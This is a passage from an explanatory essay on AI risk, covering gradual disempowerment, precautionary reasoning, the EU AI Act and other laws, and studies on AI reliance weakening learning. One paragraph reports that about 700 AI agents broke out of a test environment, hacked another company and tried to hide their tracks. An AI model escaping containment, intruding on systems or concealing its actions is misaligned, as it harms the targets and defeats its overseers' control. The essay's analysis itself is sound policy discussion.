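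This answers the fear of a sudden takeover better than the fear of gradual disempowerment, in which every AI system may do exactly what its owner asks. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think that if a human has to approve every decision, either the human tends to approve them without real scrutiny or the system loses out to a less safe one. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar pressure. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* objects that even the "normal" future seems to take most decisions away from a chief executive, and asks what would be left for human brains to do. Much of the disagreement is about whether setting goals and auditing results would give people real influence over outcomes or only a formal role.

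Narayanan and Kapoor have a good historical argument about competition. American meatpackers, steamboat operators and mine owners once neglected safety to keep up with their rivals, and regulation ended those races by making companies bear the cost of that neglect. Waymo, a cautious self-driving car company, has outlasted Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit. But safety rules wouldn't stop the hammer manufacturer's race, because buying robots to keep up with a competitor isn't neglecting safety. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although fear of losing a war is one of the strongest reasons for a state to automate.

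Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is, so calling a threat speculative in this sense is a reason to study it. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. No measurement could similarly settle whether a nuclear war will start in the next decade. They apply the word to the danger of an AI system catastrophically misinterpreting its instructions. It also fits parts of the disempowerment hypothesis, since researchers can study how governments treat citizens they don't depend on.

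*AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that a technology can have gradual effects, at least at first, and still differ in kind from earlier ones. The disempowerment hypothesis also predicts gradual effects, so slow adoption can't refute it. But slow adoption does give people more time to notice what is happening and respond.

Narayanan and Kapoor still see risks in the transition, including worse inequality, concentrated power, less social trust and heavy job losses in some occupations. They think these risks matter far more than a takeover if AI is a normal technology. They compare these risks to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk but consider them unlikely to be existential. Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, notes that their argument doesn't extend to laws against the harms of existing AI, such as deepfakes. Narayanan and Kapoor share many worries about the next decade or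 two with Kulveit and colleagues, and disagree with them mainly about where the changes lead.

### What recent progress changes

Some sceptical forecasts look weaker than they did. In 2023 Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy were still answering the claim that work on AI safety wasted resources because superintelligent machines were hundreds or thousands of years away. That timescale is harder to defend now that people are arguing about whether AGI has already arrived. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor described unreliability as a major barrier to AI agents that could handle tasks such as booking travel. OpenAI now sells an agent, Dots, that handles such tasks, though that doesn't show how reliable it is.

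The Pulse of NH's *What are the top threats posed by AI* describes an attack that OpenAI disclosed in August 2026, in which about 700 of the company's agents broke out of a test environment, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to cover their tracks. People could once dismiss AI agents evading their overseers as science fiction. It has now happened, but the testers had made it easier by deliberately removing safeguards.

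Many experts are not convinced that disaster is close. "We are very far away," says Oren Etzioni, founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in Broad and Metz's *AI could possibly end humanity* (2026). He worries more about an escaped virus. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* argues that AI needs electricity, cooling, chips and technicians, so people could usually stop a hostile system by cutting off one of them. These points do little to answer the gradual hypothesis, in which people keep the machines running because they find them useful.

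Advances in AI's abilities don't show that society is losing influence. In a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about jobs. He cites average GDP growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in occupations that seemed vulnerable. These figures are evidence against the claim that mass displacement has already happened. But slow diffusion and the model in which wages rise before they collapse both predict these figures, so they aren't evidence for one over the other.

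Narayanan and Kapoor's view can be tested, because they predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters more here, because human supervision would be a poor safeguard if AI could talk its supervisors into almost anything.

### How much caution a small chance justifies

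Even an unlikely catastrophe may deserve attention. Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. The day before the space shuttle Challenger's 1986 launch, engineers warned that cold weather made launching too dangerous. Managers overruled them, the shuttle exploded, and all seven crew members died. Emergency rooms follow Price's principle when they test many people with chest pain who turn out to be fine, because missing a heart attack is much worse than doing an unnecessary test.

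The philosopher Émile Torres objects, in Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, that multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can justify almost anything. By that logic, if someone claims that a sneeze will destroy the universe, nobody should ever sneeze. Price replies that the chances people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, and that it makes sense to listen to the leading AI researchers who are worried. Listening to them is reasonable on the question of what AI may become able to do, but they have no special knowledge of how governments treat citizens they no longer need.

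The table below shows how the precautionary argument works. All its numbers are invented, and the losses are in arbitrary units. "Cheap measures", such as tracking which decisions AI makes and keeping some staff who can work without it, cut the loss by a fifth. Halting AGI development cuts the loss by 70% but costs a hundred times as much. The expected loss is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

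| Choice | Loss if there is no threat | Loss if the threat is real | Expected loss if the chance is 1% | Expected loss if it is 10% | Expected loss if it is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 300 |
| Cheap measures | 1 | 801 | 9 | 81 | 241 |
| Halt AGI development | 100 | 400 | 103 | 130 | 190 |

With these numbers, cheap measures beat doing nothing once the chance of a real threat exceeds 0.5%, while a halt beats cheap measures only if the chance exceeds about 20%. The 20% threshold also depends on a guess about how well a halt would work. If a halt cut the loss by only 10%, it would be worse than cheap measures however likely the threat was. If the catastrophe were a thousand times worse, a halt would beat cheap measures at a chance of about 0.02%. This illustrates Torres's objection that anyone who can imagine a large enough loss can justify a drastic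 response.

Modest measures are easy to reverse. A government can drop them if the worry proves groundless and add to them if it doesn't. A halt to AGI development would be harder to undo, because companies and researchers would lose years of work even if the government later lifted it. But if the damage became permanent before any indicator detected it, modest measures might do little more than record it. Someone who expects that has a reason to act sooner and more forcefully.

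Kapoor and Narayanan also argue for restraint in their later essay. They consider a government intervention more "extraordinary" the more it acts on harms nobody has demonstrated, restricts people who didn't cause them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Preventing the spread of powerful AI would mean controlling which models companies could release. Since other developers can match the leading models within months, governments would have to keep extending that control. The United States once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it, but it later reversed that policy, and encryption made online banking possible.

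Kapoor and Narayanan favor resilience, the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Their examples concern cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the idea extends to human agency. For instance, a benefits office could keep enough trained staff to take over from its software. By contrast, a drastic response such as putting a few companies and agencies in charge of all powerful AI could worsen the loss of agency that worries its supporters, because everyone else would have less influence. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience requires many public bodies to cooperate and that the American government has a poor record of this.

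Vredenburgh identifies a gap in the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that decision-makers should avoid policies with a high enough chance of very serious harm. The principle doesn't specify how many decisions to consider together. If a town council considers only whether to let AI answer letters about housing, the added risk is tiny and the benefit is real, so the principle permits it and may even favour it. Thousands of councils could each follow the principle this way and together cause the harm they meant to avoid. If a national government considers all these decisions at once, the same principle may favour caution.

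Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will take the wider view, given their record on climate change. She also doubts that an accident would alert them in time, because a weakening system can look sound until it reaches a tipping point. Central banks now test whether banks could survive a sudden shock, and she wants researchers to develop similar tests of society's vulnerability to AI. A simple test might be to switch off a city's AI systems for a day and see whether its officials could still decide cases. Such tests are much less disruptive than a halt, and they measure the combined effect of many small decisions.

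### Whether the warnings distract from present harms

Some critics object to the effect of the warnings as well as their plausibility. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru have argued that fear of a future superintelligence distracts from what AI companies do to people today. Torres cites Kenyan workers who earned as little as $1.32 an hour for sorting through descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build its models. The work left some of them traumatised. Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and Hiemstra, in *Artificial intelligence there are problems we need to address right now*, point to AI's use of electricity and society's growing dependence on big technology companies.

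On this view, the distraction benefits the companies. Undark argues that warning about a hypothetical threat takes far less sacrifice than fixing an existing one. A 2023 editorial in Nature, which Price criticises, claimed that the image of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. However, according to The Pulse of NH, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower AI development in September 2026 in response to the dangers. That would be surprising if they only wanted investment, although such statements are easy to make and leading companies could benefit from rules that held back their rivals. In any case, a company's motives for giving a warning don't show whether it is true.

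Torres also rejects the usual definition of an existential catastrophe, because some of its best-known proponents imagine humanity's potential as space colonies and trillions of digital people. This objection is strong against anyone who would sacrifice living people for that future, but much weaker against Krook or Kulveit and colleagues, who are concerned with whether people will have a say in their own lives.

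To test the claim that warnings distract people, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Each group read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would not differ between groups.

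Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a smaller, statistically uncertain amount in the third, though they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. The main sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Participants in the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

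The experiments measured the effect of a few headlines, which may differ from that of years of news coverage. Participants also rated the harms separately, whereas a minister with time for one bill or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between them. In the University of Zurich's account of the study, Hoes claims only that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" make people less alert to present ones. The results are good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't stop the public caring about present harms, but they don't show whether lawmakers and funders neglect those harms.

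Price sees no need to choose between present and future risks, because the same institutions will have to govern both and today's decisions limit what people can do later. This argument applies especially to losses of agency and community, which often begin as the harms that critics already complain about. If a town depends on one company's AI to run its services, it has a problem with corporate power now and has also taken an early step towards disempowerment. The two concerns compete more directly when a proposal deals only with future systems. Halting the development of AGI, for example, would do little for workers who are underpaid for labelling data today.

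## The case that narrower laws are enough

People can accept that AI damages judgment, culture and social ties without considering artificial general intelligence a catastrophic threat. Societies limit the harm from cars, medicines and banks with rules against particular acts, and many regulators and technologists think the same approach will work for AI.

### The argument for specific rules

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, made this argument in 2024 against a Californian bill on the safety of large AI models. He wrote that an electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and that it makes more sense to regulate the blender than the motor. Lina Khan, who then ran the US Federal Trade Commission, said in 2023 that "there is no AI exemption to the laws on the books". Her claim is weaker, because a law can apply to AI without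 being sufficient. Kapoor and Narayanan come close to Ng's position when they ask governments to act on demonstrated harms through normal lawmaking.

The main argument for narrower laws is that courts can decide whether someone has broken them. If a law forbids companies to trick customers into harmful purchases, prosecutors know what to prove and companies know what to avoid. If a law instead prohibited causing "a loss of human agency", nobody could tell before a trial whether the maker of a navigation app had broken it by making users worse at finding their way, or an accountant by leaving clients less able to do their own taxes.

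The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI obliges the states that join it to respect individual autonomy, but it is too general for a company to learn from it which of its products to change. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes the convention's official commentary, which describes its principles as "purposefully drafted at a high level of generality".

A rule can protect agency without being vague. German administrative law lets a public authority issue a fully automated decision only if a statute permits it and the decision involves no discretion. A court can check both conditions. The rule keeps a human involved in every case that calls for judgment, without having to define agency.

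Legislators can also amend a specific law when a new harm appears. The EU AI Act, as adopted in June 2024, did not ban apps that make fake nude images of real people. Such apps spread, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added a ban, along with one on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans apply from December 2, 2026, about two and a half years after the original law was adopted. That is quick for legislation, though these images had identifiable victims and almost no one defended them.

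### Manipulation under the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the most detailed test of whether specific rules can protect people's judgment. Article 5, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, bans certain kinds of manipulation. Germany's regulator, in the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, breaks the main ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Somebody sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
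2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A companion ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It also requires significant harm.

The European Commission's *Recital 29*, the Act's explanatory text on these bans, describes manipulation as damaging autonomy and free choice. But its description of significant harm emphasizes effects on physical or psychological health or on financial interests. An app that uses invented deadlines to push an indebted man into a ruinous loan could meet all four conditions. The tenant whose assistant answered the landlord's letters for two years would have no case, because nobody deceived the tenant and the letters were good. Krook's benevolent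 AGI, which gives everyone excellent advice until they stop deciding for themselves, would also be lawful.

The ban probably could not cover the tenant without also covering spellcheckers and tax software. Still, the ban is wider than it may look. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that studies data protection, notes that it applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. The recital also includes "harms that may be accumulated over time", so an app that led people into debt through many small steps would not be exempt merely because each step was minor.

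That phrase sounds like Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk but covers less. A regulator could add up the harm that one manipulative practice does over time, but not the combined effects of a thousand companies' honest products. Under the recital, common and legitimate commercial practices, including lawful advertising, don't in themselves count as harmful manipulation. Recitals also guide how judges interpret a law but are not binding in themselves.

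Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after it took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any enforcement. Responsibility for enforcement is also scattered. Ireland's bill, for example, would divide the bans among its central bank, its workplace tribunal, its media regulator and its data-protection authority. One of the main attractions of specific rules is that courts clarify them, but they can do so only once somebody brings a case.

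The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not apply where Kulveit and colleagues would expect some of the greatest pressure to replace people.

### The duty to keep a human in charge

The AI Act's other main protection for agency is its rule on human oversight, which applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations.

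This answers part of the disempowerment argument, since it stops a company from selling a hiring system that no recruiter can overrule. But a recruiter who can overrule the system may not use her own judgment. If she has 400 applications to clear by Friday and accepts every recommendation, the system may still comply with the oversight rule, although in practice it has made every decision.

The Act also puts most of the responsibility for automation bias on the companies that supply AI systems. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) conclude in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The recruiter's employer, for instance, sets her workload. Laux and Ruschemeier also think the duty to make people aware of the bias will be hard to enforce. That seems right, because an inspector can check whether a warning appears on a screen but not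 whether anyone takes it in.

For most systems the rule doesn't apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus* postponed it from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to comply. An office that decides benefit claims could therefore use a system without the required oversight for nearly four more years.

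The European Parliament and Council said the delay was needed because technical standards and the national bodies meant to check compliance were behind schedule. In the same amendment, they softened a duty on employers, who once had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently and now only have to take measures to support that understanding. Specific laws are easy to amend, so legislators can weaken them as well as repair them.

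Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily. The court thus extended a specific rule to a case where a human was only nominally in charge. However, the right has exceptions for contracts that require automation, for decisions that another law authorises, and for explicit consent, which people give easily when the alternative is a longer wait.

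### Persuasion on a large scale

The AI Act has separate duties for systemic risk, which it defines as a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The definition includes negative effects on "the society as a whole", so it does not require an individual victim. A code of practice, which the European Commission describes as voluntary, suggests how companies can comply. Its safety chapter concerns only the few companies that make the most advanced models.

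That chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists four risks that signatories must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and "harmful manipulation". Harmful manipulation here means strategically distorting behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers with persuasion, deception or personalised messages.

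This comes much closer to covering a threat to collective judgment than the ban in Article 5 does. A company would have to consider whether its model could help someone sway an electorate, even if no voter could prove an injury. But "strategic" suggests that someone has a plan. If millions of people came to share a chatbot's opinions simply because they kept asking it what to think, it isn't clear that the definition would apply.

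Companies are still working out how to test for harmful manipulation. Participants at a meeting of the code's signatories discussed how to define realistic scenarios for it (CADE, *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*). Google DeepMind (2026) has added an "exploratory" threshold for it to its safety rules, covering models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically in ways that could cause severe harm.

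"Loss of control" in the code means humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The worry about gradual disempowerment is that humans will lose control of an economy or a government, which could happen even if every model still obeyed its owner and shut down on request.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signatories must also identify systemic risks beyond the four the code names. For these other risks, the code mentions concentration of power, democratic processes and public mental health, and it treats a risk as more serious if it is difficult or impossible to reverse. A conscientious company could therefore study gradual disempowerment under the existing code. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and assesses only its own models.

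A systemic risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but homogenisation may depend more on how many people use a chatbot than on how capable it is. Under the code, a model's reach can contribute to a systemic risk but is not enough on its own.

### Laws on companionship

Several legislatures have passed laws on products that might contribute to people drifting apart, though none has tried to stop the drift itself. Europe's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services every year and to reduce those risks. They include harm to civic discourse, elections and people's physical and mental well-being.

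These duties are well suited to addressing widespread harm, because regulators can act on a product's effect on a population without finding an injured user. They apply to a service only after the European Commission designates it as a very large platform or search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, far above the threshold. But a companion app with two million users would stay below it, even if each user spent five hours a day on the app.

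California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots directly. Operators must tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might be misled, and must have a procedure for conversations about suicide and self-harm. If they know a user is a child, they must remind the child at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

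The strength of this kind of rule is that a Californian judge can easily tell whether a reminder appeared on time, but the reminder deals with only a small part of the worry. Apart from the suicide procedure, the law does almost nothing for a lonely adult who knows that the companion is a machine and prefers it to people. It also does nothing for the woman who asks a chatbot about her car when she used to ring her brother, and few people would want a law that stopped her. The law doesn't depend on how much such products affect loneliness, which is a question for research.

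China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 went much further than California's law. It forbade providers from designing services with the goal of replacing social interaction, controlling users' psychology or inducing addiction, and it required them to remind users to stop after two hours of continuous use. This is the most direct legal statement of the harm to community, and it shows that a government can define that harm in legal terms. But a company could replace people's friendships by making a very pleasant product, even if that was not its goal.

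The draft also shows a danger of wider rules. It told providers to train their systems on data that conforms to "core socialist values". A state that takes responsibility for its citizens' relationships with machines gains a reason to control what those machines say, and may protect community at the expense of diversity. Defenders of narrow laws can fairly point out that requiring a three-hour reminder doesn't give a government that control.

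### Laws on cultural variety

The main treaty on cultural diversity is UNESCO's 2005 convention on the diversity of cultural expressions, which has more than 150 parties, though the United States is not one of them. It confirms that states may support their own culture with subsidies, quotas and public broadcasting. It also lets a state take special measures when cultural expressions on its territory are "at risk of extinction" or under serious threat.

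The convention mostly gives governments permission to act. It doesn't require companies to do anything, and a state that joins can reject even its non-binding conciliation process for disputes. It also predates chatbots by many years. The parties have discussed adding a protocol on digital technology, including AI, but none is in force.

National and regional laws have more effect. EU law, for example, requires streaming services to fill at least 30% of their catalogues with European works. Regulators can count the titles, so they can tell when a service breaks the rule. However, the quota is based on where works come from, so it does not prevent them from becoming more alike. If scriptwriters in Lyon, Kraków and Porto all took their plots from the same AI model, a catalogue could meet the quota while its stories became harder to tell apart.

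Of the three losses, the loss of diversity fits worst into laws based on injury. A novelist can sue someone who copies her book, but not because other people's novels have come to resemble one another. Diversity can decline even when each reader is satisfied and each writer has a better manuscript. The EU code's long list of example societal risks includes non-human welfare but not cultural variety.

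### Catastrophes that lawmakers count in deaths and dollars

Some American laws use the word "catastrophic". California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as expert help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

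New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The act used a similar idea, "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Lawmakers later agreed with the governor to bring the act closer to California's law, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

These thresholds do what defenders of specific laws want, because a court can count deaths and add up the cost of damage. Like other counts of deaths and damage, they don't measure losses of agency, diversity and community. California's requirement of a single incident also excludes accumulative risk, however large it becomes.

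Druzin and colleagues make a different criticism of existing regulation, which they think deals with AI's dangers piecemeal. They argue that international law already obliges states to guard against human extinction, even without scientific certainty. Their argument relies heavily on the right to life, so it would do little for people who fear a catastrophe that leaves everyone alive. A lawyer who wanted a similar duty to protect human agency would have to base it on another right, such as the right to take part in government.

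The table sets the harms against the laws that come nearest to them.

| Harm | Nearest laws | What they reach | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI manipulates someone into a harmful decision | EU AI Act, Article 5 | Deception or exploitation that causes significant harm | Honest advice that leaves people unable to judge |
| Officials or employers approve whatever AI recommends | EU AI Act, Article 14; GDPR, Article 22 | Systems nobody can overrule; decisions made solely by machine | A human who could intervene but never does |
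| AI shifts the beliefs of a population | EU code of practice; Digital Services Act | Strategic manipulation; risks from very large platforms | Drift that nobody planned |
| People become dependent on AI companions | SB 243; China's rules | Disclosure, crisis procedures, reminders | Adults who knowingly prefer a machine |
| Writing and art become more alike | UNESCO convention; national quotas | Support for local works | Similarity among works, whatever their origin |
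| People lose influence over society as a whole | None directly | Parts of the problem, through the laws above | The combined effect |

### A million lawful delegations

The last row is the hardest case for this position, as an invented example shows. Over five years, 900,000 households in one country let AI assistants choose their insurance, answer their official letters and advise them how to vote. In the same period, 90,000 companies let AI hire staff and set prices, and 10,000 public offices let it assess permits and draft local rules. Everyone agrees to this, the systems work well, and each has a stop button. By the end, officials ask AI what citizens want, citizens ask AI what to think of the officials, and no human forms an independent judgment.

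A lawyer who wanted to challenge this would struggle to find a breach. The manipulation ban doesn't apply, because nobody deceived anyone. Many of the households have no duties under the AI Act, which exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. From December 2027 the oversight rule would cover the hiring systems and some of those in public offices, but their owners could cite the stop buttons as evidence of oversight. The GDPR might help a job applicant rejected without human involvement get a fresh review from a recruiter, but the other 999,999 delegations would continue.

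The systemic-risk rules look more promising because they concern society as a whole, but they could miss the combined effect of many companies. If 40 companies supplied the assistants, each could truthfully report that its own model had a modest effect, and nobody would be responsible for the total. Uuk and colleagues describe the same gap in politics, where subtle manipulation in many messages could change the result of an election without violating any individual's rights.

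The lawyer would also have trouble finding a client, because courts usually require a plaintiff who has suffered a particular injury, and here everybody has lost a little influence and most people are content. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not cover this loss either, because they define catastrophic harm by deaths, serious injuries and monetary damage.

Laws already address some harms that build up from many small sources. No single car makes a city's air dangerous to breathe, so under the US Clean Air Act, regulators set a maximum concentration for each major pollutant, and states must plan how to meet it. The authorities then use that overall limit to decide what to require of cars and factories. This only works if the pollutant can be measured, and there is no agreed measure of how much influence people have over their society.

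A rough measure would be enough for some decisions. A legislature could require an official to examine the file in at least a certain share of benefit refusals, and have the figure published for each department. Such a rule would be as specific as Ng could ask for, and it would deal with the total as well as the single case. The million delegations are therefore a stronger objection to the claim that present laws are enough than to the claim that specific laws could be. The approach would work less well for private decisions, because a government could hardly limit how many people ask a chatbot whom to vote for without taking away some of the freedom it meant to protect.

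### Older branches of law

Those who think narrower laws are enough can reply that competition, labour, tax and election law already deal with power in general, so they could address these effects without mentioning agency. This reply has some merit, because none of the four depends on identifying someone who was deceived.

Competition law would matter most if one company supplied all the assistants. The American government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and won in August 2024. In September 2025 the judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its AI assistant, Gemini. So a law from 1890 could restrain an AI product that barely existed when the case began. But the case took almost five years, which is a long time in a market changing as fast as AI. Competition law also aims at rivalry between companies, so it might give people more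 assistants to choose from without changing how much they let assistants decide for them.

Labour law can keep particular decisions and tasks with people. The agreement that ended the Hollywood writers' strike in 2023 stopped studios from requiring writers to use AI, which protected the writers' judgment and perhaps some variety in their scripts. The writers won this because studios still needed them. Workers whom AI had replaced would not have that leverage, and this is the loss of implicit alignment that Kulveit and colleagues predict. Legislatures can protect such workers, but in October 2025 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on AI to discipline or dismiss workers.

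Tax law could slow the replacement of people by taxing computing more and wages less. Lawmakers would not have to define agency, because a tax authority only has to measure money. But the tax would only raise the price of automating a decision, and a rich company or a frightened government might pay it.

The best example of a court acting on a collective harm is the Romanian constitutional court's decision in December 2024 to annul the first round of a presidential election, after intelligence reports of a coordinated campaign on TikTok. The court didn't need to identify any voter who had changed sides. But it was judging one event with a date and a result, and a slow change in how voters form their opinions would give a court no comparable moment to act. Annulling an election also severely interferes with people's influence over their government.

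Regulators have so far enforced the newer laws most strongly where breaches were easiest to prove. In 2025 Italy's data-protection authority fined the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million for processing personal data without a proper legal basis and not checking users' ages. The fine did not depend on whether Replika helped or harmed its users' friendships. The European Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, an inadequate advertisement archive and obstacles to researchers.

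Enforcement shows signs of becoming more ambitious. In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's endless scrolling and automatic playback broke the Digital Services Act by encouraging compulsive use. The case concerns people's control over their own time, which is close to agency. A final decision against TikTok would be much better evidence that narrower laws are enough than fines over paperwork are, because it would show that a regulator can prove a widespread loss of self-control and make a company redesign its product.

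## Whether reliance on AI weakens people's own judgment

Laws against manipulation do little for someone who gets honest help from AI and gradually becomes unable to manage without it. Researchers have begun to measure how often that happens. Some take an AI tool away from its users and test how well they do alone. Others search real conversations with AI for signs that people have let it make judgments for them.

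### Learning with a chatbot

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly a thousand high school pupils practising mathematics. Some used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, some used GPT Tutor, which had extra instructions designed to protect learning, and the rest had no AI. The trial ran at a Turkish school in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

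During practice, GPT Base raised grades by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. When the pupils then worked without AI, those who had used GPT Base got grades 17% lower than those who had never had a chatbot. A pupil who would otherwise have scored 60 would get about 50. GPT Tutor's safeguards prevented most of this harm. But Bastani and colleagues don't claim that its users learned more than pupils without AI, a modest result given their much higher practice grades.

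The pupils who used AI, even the high achievers, were too optimistic about their own learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine. A school that asked its pupils whether the chatbot was helping would probably have missed the problem.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in American adults. In their first experiment, 354 paid online participants worked through 15 fraction problems. About half could ask GPT-5, which already had the solutions, for help with the first 12. The researchers then removed it without warning. On the last three problems, people who had lost the AI solved 57% and skipped 20%, while people who had never had it solved 74% and skipped 11%.

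Those gaps are probably too large. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass that check by copying the AI's answers. In all, exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the AI group probably kept more people who were bad at fractions.

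In the second experiment, with 667 people, the researchers first tested everyone's skill without AI. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% against 77%). The 6-point gap is a fifth of a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a small effect. The gap in skipped problems, 10% against 7%, could easily have been due to chance. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, showed the same general pattern.

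How people used the AI seemed to affect how well they later did without it. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and these people solved 65% of the later problems, which they worked on alone. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost as many as the comparison group, and those who said they hadn't used the AI solved 89%. All these groups had similar scores at the start. But people chose how to use the AI, so the difference may partly reflect how much effort they were willing to make.

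Participants were paid the same whether or not their answers were right, and a session lasted about 15 minutes. Someone who had just watched AI solve a dozen problems might reasonably not bother with three more. So the experiments are better evidence that AI can quickly reduce effort than that it erodes ability, and they don't show whether either effect lasts until the next day.

Other research has found that AI can help people learn. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people algebra or statistics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors, or no help. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help, though its gains did not differ significantly from those of the group given tutors' hints. In this experiment ChatGPT wrote hints that people usually write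 for teaching software, whereas many of the Turkish pupils had it do their work for them.

More capable models may not change this much. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools earlier studies, found no significant difference in results between ChatGPT versions, subjects or course lengths. One possible reason is that coursework rarely needs more than the older models could do. If so, Bastani and colleagues' results with GPT-4 are still relevant, even though the model is out of date.

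### Doctors who already had the skill

Pupils are still learning, so AI may stop them acquiring a skill. The evidence on whether it can also weaken skills people already have comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. From late 2021 the doctors used AI for some examinations and not for others. The researchers compared unassisted examinations in the three months before AI was introduced with those in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. Allowing for chance, the true fall could be between 1.6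 and 10.5 percentage points.

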